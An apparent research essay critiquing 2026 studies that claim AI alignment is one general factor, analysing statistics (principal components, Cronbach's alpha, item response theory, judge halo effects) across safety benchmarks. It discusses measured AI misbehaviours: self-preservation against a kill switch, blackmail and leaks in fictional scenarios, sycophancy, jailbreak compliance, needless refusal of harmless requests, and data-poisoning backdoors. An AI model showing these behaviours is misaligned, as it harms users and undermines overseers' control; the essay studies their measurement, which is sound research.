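In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under growing pressure. In one, a user wants help with an investor pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user mentions that they raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5 against criteria written for that scenario. The scores cover 37 behaviours, including honesty, sycophancy, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to adversarial prompts, but not backdoors.

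Of the 666 correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance in the scores and the second only 7.8%. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment is a unified construct, like general intelligence.

Their analysis doesn't test this directly. Principal component analysis summarizes scores and doesn't measure how well a one-factor model fits. The sample is also small, as they acknowledge, with fewer models than behaviours. They checked that the first component was larger than random data would produce. But with only 24 models, random data can produce a component that explains 14% of the variance, so they would have missed a real second component that explained 10%.

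They also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as evidence that the behaviours measure one thing. For standardized scores, alpha depends only on the number of measures, k, and their average correlation, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, this gives an alpha of 0.978. If the behaviours instead formed two unrelated groups of about equal size, with correlations of 0.41 within each group and zero between them, the average correlation would be 0.2 and alpha would still be 0.90. A high alpha is therefore weak evidence for a single factor when there are this many measures. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that such statistics depend partly on which samples the judge scored, so they don't show that the judge is reliable either.

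Many of the behaviours also overlap. Sixteen of the 37 concern honesty or manipulation, including deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and lying by omission. Loadings on the first component averaged 0.91 for behaviours about manipulation but 0.57 for those about adversarial attacks. The component may therefore mostly measure whether a model deceives or manipulates users.

Self-preservation was the one behaviour with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models with better general alignment try less to preserve themselves. But their scoring guide gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch. Unless they reversed these scores before the analysis, a negative loading means that the better-aligned models did slightly worse on this test. With 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 is compatible with a true value from about −0.49 to 0.30,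 so self-preservation may be unrelated to the other behaviours.

The single judge is another possible source of the general factor. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on 50 conversations, but the two rarely agreed on which specific faults a model had shown. Petrova and Burden also used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges and found that Claude did not favour Claude models. This doesn't rule out a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. The judge scored the conversations separately, but a model may have the same careful, polite style in all of them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, measured halo as the leftover correlation between a judge's scores for different traits. This correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge.

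Adding judges would help less than one might expect, because they make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges they were worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

### Three factors for eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight existing benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing and takes into account that some questions are harder or more informative than others. The probability of a safe answer is

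P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and an a of 2, a model with an ability of 1 answers safely half the time, and a model with an ability of 2 does so 88% of the time. The team estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis of the eight abilities in the 134 models with complete scores.

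One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97, but the RMSEA was still above the usual cut-off. Some other checks favoured two factors, so the team treats "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
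| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Trained measure of similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Trained classifier | Truthfulness |
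| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. If needless refusal counts as a failure, the factor behind these correlations can't be a general tendency to fail.

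Across the eight benchmarks, the average correlation between abilities was only 0.10, compared with 0.54 in Petrova and Burden's study. A difference in scoring helps to explain the gap. A model that refused everything would do very well on HarmBench and very badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Petrova and Burden's scale combines appropriateness and helpfulness in a single score, and an answer must be both to earn a 5.

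The truthfulness and refusal factors had a correlation of 0.01, which would mean that a model's tendency to repeat misconceptions is almost unrelated to how often it helps with harmful requests. But truthfulness and refusal may be negatively related, because the truthfulness factor also includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal, and TruthfulQA by itself correlated at −0.56 with AHB. TruthfulQA is also a narrow test of hallucination, since it has no questions about obscure facts such as birthdays.

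### Factors that match the scoring methods

The benchmarks' subject matter doesn't explain the three factors very well. HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench all test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but each belongs to a different factor. "Contextual harm" is also an odd name for a factor that includes AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful.

The scoring methods explain the grouping better. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the first factor, smaller trained models scored the two in the second, and string matching scored the two in the third. A random split of the benchmarks into groups of four, two and two would match the scoring methods this well only 1 time in 210. This figure slightly overstates the match, because it relies on counting TruthfulQA's similarity measure and Do-Not-Answer's classifier as one method, when they could reasonably count as two.

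String matching usually looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It therefore counts a model that declines in unusual words as having complied, and one that apologizes before giving harmful instructions as having refused. Models phrase refusals differently, which would affect scores on both string-matched benchmarks. Scores on the two could correlate for this reason alone, an effect called method variance.

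Researchers could test this explanation by rescoring the saved answers, first using HarmBench's judge on the AdvBench answers. If AdvBench then joined the refusal factor, the third factor probably came from string matching. If AdvBench stayed with Health-ORSC, scoring would be a less likely explanation. Rescoring Do-Not-Answer the same way would show whether it still belongs with TruthfulQA, and whether truthfulness remains unrelated to refusal without it.

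Each benchmark needs at least two scoring methods, as in Campbell and Fiske's design, because using one judge for all eight could create a general factor out of that judge's biases. Researchers could then check whether a language model's HarmBench scores correlate more strongly with HarmBench scores from string matching or with the same language model's scores on other benchmarks.

### Refusal in ten languages

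Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked the narrower question of whether models that refuse one kind of harmful request also refuse others. They collected 1.9 million answers to prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm, including theft, weapons and self-harm. In their analysis, the first factor captured 7.37 times as much variance as the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat refusal as one-dimensional. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

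This is reasonable evidence that refusal is fairly general across kinds of harm, and it fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that many kinds of harmful answer depend on the same weights. It doesn't show whether refusal correlates with truthfulness. GPT-5.2 scored all the answers, making this one of two studies with a single judge. Both found one dominant factor, while the study with three kinds of scoring found three. Method variance would produce this pattern, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

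Zhang and colleagues tested only 16 models, but they counted 61 "model configurations" because they ran most of the models at four settings that control how random the answers are. Estimated abilities hardly differed between configurations of the same model, with a correlation of 0.997. The formula for judges also applies here, so four configurations of one model count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.997) = 1.002 independent models. The team repeated their main analysis with only the 16 models and got almost the same ranking, but this check did not cover the number of factors.

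Even the 16 models aren't independent, because they come from only five developers. Models from one developer often share training data and safety training, and sometimes a base model. Configurations of Grok complied with 5.3% to 28.1% of the harmful prompts, whereas no configuration of GPT, Claude or DeepSeek complied with more than 6.6%. If Grok is more compliant in every category, the gap between Grok and the rest could produce a strong first factor even if compliance rates in the different categories were uncorrelated among the other models. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would test this.

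Petrova and Burden's sample has the same problem. Three of their four highest-scoring models come from Anthropic, and the three lowest come from Mistral. If models from the same developer correlate at 0.5, the 24 models would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. A correlation of 0.54 between two behaviours has a 95% range of roughly 0.17 to 0.77 with 24 independent models, but −0.05 to 0.85 with 12. The larger sample of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues includes 36 Qwen models, plus GPT-4o mini and a dated version of it, so its 134 models also carry less information than 134 independent ones would.

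### General capability as a confounder

Failure rates may also be correlated because some models are more capable than others. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), using an earlier generation of models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. Their capability score was the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 standard benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks, where higher always meant safer.

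The correlation with capability was 0.81 for TruthfulQA scores, between −0.28 and −0.43 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, and −0.67 for resistance to sycophancy. More capable models repeated fewer misconceptions, but were easier to jailbreak and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If nothing else connected truthfulness with jailbreak resistance, capability alone could make them correlate at about 0.81 × −0.43 = −0.35. A researcher who ignored capability might conclude that truthfulness and safety conflict inside the models.

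Later results show that these relationships aren't stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge benchmarks. Capability had a correlation of 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. In an expanded sample of about 40 models, the correlations were 0.34 and −0.16, though chance could explain both changes. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and a different measure of safety.

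In Petrova and Burden's study, general alignment correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability in 19 models, so capability could account for about half of its variance. Adjusting for capability probably wouldn't remove their factor. Two behaviours with loadings of 0.9 would correlate at 0.81. If capability is related to them only through the general factor, it correlates with each at 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65, and their correlation at a fixed level of capability would be

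(0.81 − 0.65²) / (1 − 0.65²) = 0.67.

But this adjustment doesn't account for developers that put more effort into every kind of safety. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training for different goals could explain their result.

Wang, Han and colleagues also show how misleading a small sample can be. Across seven models, the ability to recognize harmless behaviour in records of AI agents at work had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing or failing to complete harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A test for the number of factors in their data did not support any, although 18 models are too few to rule one out.

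The study's strongest result was a correlation of 0.72 between safety on harmful tasks and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for capability. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation mainly shows that two measures of the same failure agree. Resampling whole developers instead of single models, to allow for similarities between models from the same developer, gave a range of 0.17 to 0.97. The relationship is therefore probably positive, but its strength is very uncertain.

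### From differences between models to the inside of one model

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm "mainly through a shared mechanism". Petrova and Burden suggest that training a model on one good behaviour may improve others. Both teams infer how a single model works from correlations across models, but those correlations can't support the inference by themselves.

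Suppose researchers test two groups of four models on harmful requests that also have a factual answer, so each prompt can reveal both hallucination and harmful compliance. In the first group, separate internal signals cause the two failures, and the signals vary independently across prompts. In the second group, one signal causes both. Each model hallucinates when the signal passes one threshold and complies when it passes another, and the developers have set these thresholds differently.

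| Group | Model | Hallucination | Harmful compliance | Both on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Separate signals | B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Separate signals | C | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Separate signals | D | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| One signal | E | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One signal | F | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| One signal | G | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| One signal | H | 30% | 30% | 30% |

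Across models A to D, the rates of hallucination and harmful compliance are perfectly correlated, perhaps because some developers were more careful about both problems. But within each model, the two failures occur together only as often as chance predicts. In model D, for example, each failure occurs 40% of the time, and both occur together 16% of the time (40% × 40%). Reducing the hallucination signal in any of these models would leave harmful compliance unchanged.

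Across models E to H, the correlation between the failure rates is zero. Yet in model F, every prompt that causes a hallucination also causes harmful compliance, and weakening a single signal would reduce both failures. A factor analysis of failure rates would produce a general factor for the first group, where the failures have separate causes, but would not reveal the common cause in the second.

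Psychologists face the same problem with people. *Visibility predicts priming within but not between people* (2013) concerns priming, the effect of one stimulus on how someone responds to the next. Within the same person, priming varied with how easy a stimulus was to see, but differences between people in how well they saw it did not predict differences in priming. The paper quotes an argument by Borsboom and colleagues that any theory of what happens within individuals is compatible with any theory of how individuals differ, except perhaps in the simplest laboratory tasks.

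Training one behaviour and measuring the others would better test the transfer that Petrova and Burden predict. Hunter and colleagues found some transfer this way, though the traits they studied didn't include hallucination or harmful compliance.

None of these studies across models measured backdoors. To include them, researchers would need an intermediate dose of poison, at which the attack works better on some models than on others. If an attack always succeeds, as it did with 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or always fails, its success rate doesn't vary between models and can't correlate with other failure rates. Researchers would also need to be able to train the models, so outside researchers would mostly be limited to open-weight models and have fewer developers to compare.
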